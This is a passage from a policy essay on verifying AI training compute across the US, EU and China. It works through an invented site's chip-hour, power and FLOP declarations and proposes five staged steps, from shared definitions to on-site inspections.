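| Chip-hours | 108 million available, 106.4 million used | The whole quarter | 10% | Cloud provider's logs and bills | The other two governments |
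| Peak power | 87 MW | Whole site, any source | 5% | Grid contract, generator permits | The other two governments |
| Site electricity | 131 GWh, none generated on site | Whole site, any source | 2% | Utility bills | Public, within a national total |
| Server electricity | 109 GWh | Metered at the servers | 5% | Server meter logs | The other two governments |

A reader can check the entries against each other. The site used 131 GWh in 2,160 hours, an average of 61 MW. This is 70% of its peak, in the middle of the range Epoch AI considers typical. The two electricity figures give a PUE of 1.2, so the form needs no separate field for it.

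The second part covers the model. For simplicity, it assumes that every activity ran at the same speed as pre-training.

| Activity | 10^25 FLOP | Million chip-hours | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 50.4 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 7.0 | 30% |
| Private synthetic data | 1.2 | 8.4 | 30% |
| Discarded branches | 0.8 | 5.6 | 30% |
| Teacher model | 5.0 | 35.0 | 10% |
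| Recomputation | 1.5 | Included in pre-training | 30% |
| Total | 16.7 | 106.4 | |

The wider margins are for activities that developers track less carefully. The developer would attach its token counts, number of active parameters and chip logs as evidence. Only its own regulator would see these, since they reveal the model's size. The other governments would instead receive two ranges, like those that chemical plants declare. The EU's count of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP falls between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, and the full count falls between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26.

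On the form's figures, 1.6 million chip-hours are unused. If the chips really ran at 40% utilization, those hours could hide a run of only 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same speed, well below the EU's threshold. If they ran at 50%, the hidden run could be as large as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the form is much weaker if nobody checks the utilization.

A government could turn all this into a national declaration by adding up the figures for sites above a size limit. Jhaveri and Palat propose a limit of 10 MW of computing equipment, which means 12 MW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.2. A limit of 10 MW for the whole site would therefore be a little stricter.

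### Five steps, and how to tell whether they worked

The order below is also an illustration. It starts with work that reveals no secrets, and each step is meant to be useful even if the next never happens.

| Step | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared definitions | All three calculate the six items in the invented run to within 2% of each other | Their totals differ by a factor of two, or the text omits numerical precision |
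| 2. Joint calibration | Each team's FLOP count is within 5% of the known total, and they agree on why their energy readings differ | One side bars observers or withholds its meter logs |
| 3. National totals | Each total states its date, precision and treatment of rented chips, and falls within the range of outside estimates | A total jumps and the government doesn't recalculate earlier years |
| 4. Site lists | Every large site that a rival knows about is on the list, with a chip count that fits its images | A known campus is missing, or the list leaks |
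| 5. Checks | Inspectors choose a site, count a random sample of servers and get an answer to every mismatch | The host refuses entry or leaves a mismatch unexplained |

**Shared definitions.** Each government's engineers would receive the same written description of a run and calculate the figures separately. The exercise needs no real data and could finish before the Manchester summit. All three governments would probably agree to it, since they already work together in standards committees. If it failed, the most likely cause would be a disagreement over the teacher model.

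**Joint calibration.** The three would train the same small model from public code and public data. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, for example, takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization would need about 34 hours. China would probably use its own chips, and 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would need about 44 hours at the same utilization. If the job took 71 hours instead, observers would learn that those chips reached only 25% utilization.

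Analysts need that number to avoid false accusations, and for the same reason Beijing might not want to reveal it. China could use an older type of chip at first, which would test the meters and the procedure without measuring the utilization of its best clusters. Washington would have to ensure its export rules let American engineers take part. A calibration on these terms seems achievable in 2027 if the dialogue survives, though less likely than agreement on the definitions.

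China already publishes a national total for computing speed, but the EU and the United States are better placed to report electricity use. None of the three separates AI from other computing, so the first national totals would have to cover data centers of all kinds.

The first exchange should cover electricity use, with computing speed added once the United States and the EU have asked their companies for chip counts. The EU would sign quickly. China might accept a single total, which would not reveal how many of its chips came from Nvidia. The United States is the least certain to sign, because it would need a new law or a broader survey to produce a compute figure.

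**Site lists.** A list of Chinese sites by chip type would show where restricted Nvidia chips had ended up, and American officials could hardly ignore it. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to such a list while export controls are tightening. They might accept one that gives each site's peak power and total FP16 speed but not its chip types. A rival could still check the power figures against its satellite images, and would notice if Horinger or Colossus 2 were missing.

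The first inspections could be at sites the host offers, and later ones at sites the visitors choose. A small team could count 60 of the 6,250 servers at the invented site in a short visit. The EU could begin with a willing partner such as Britain, which has offered to share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries. The United States and China would probably agree to inspections only after a serious incident that frightened both of them.
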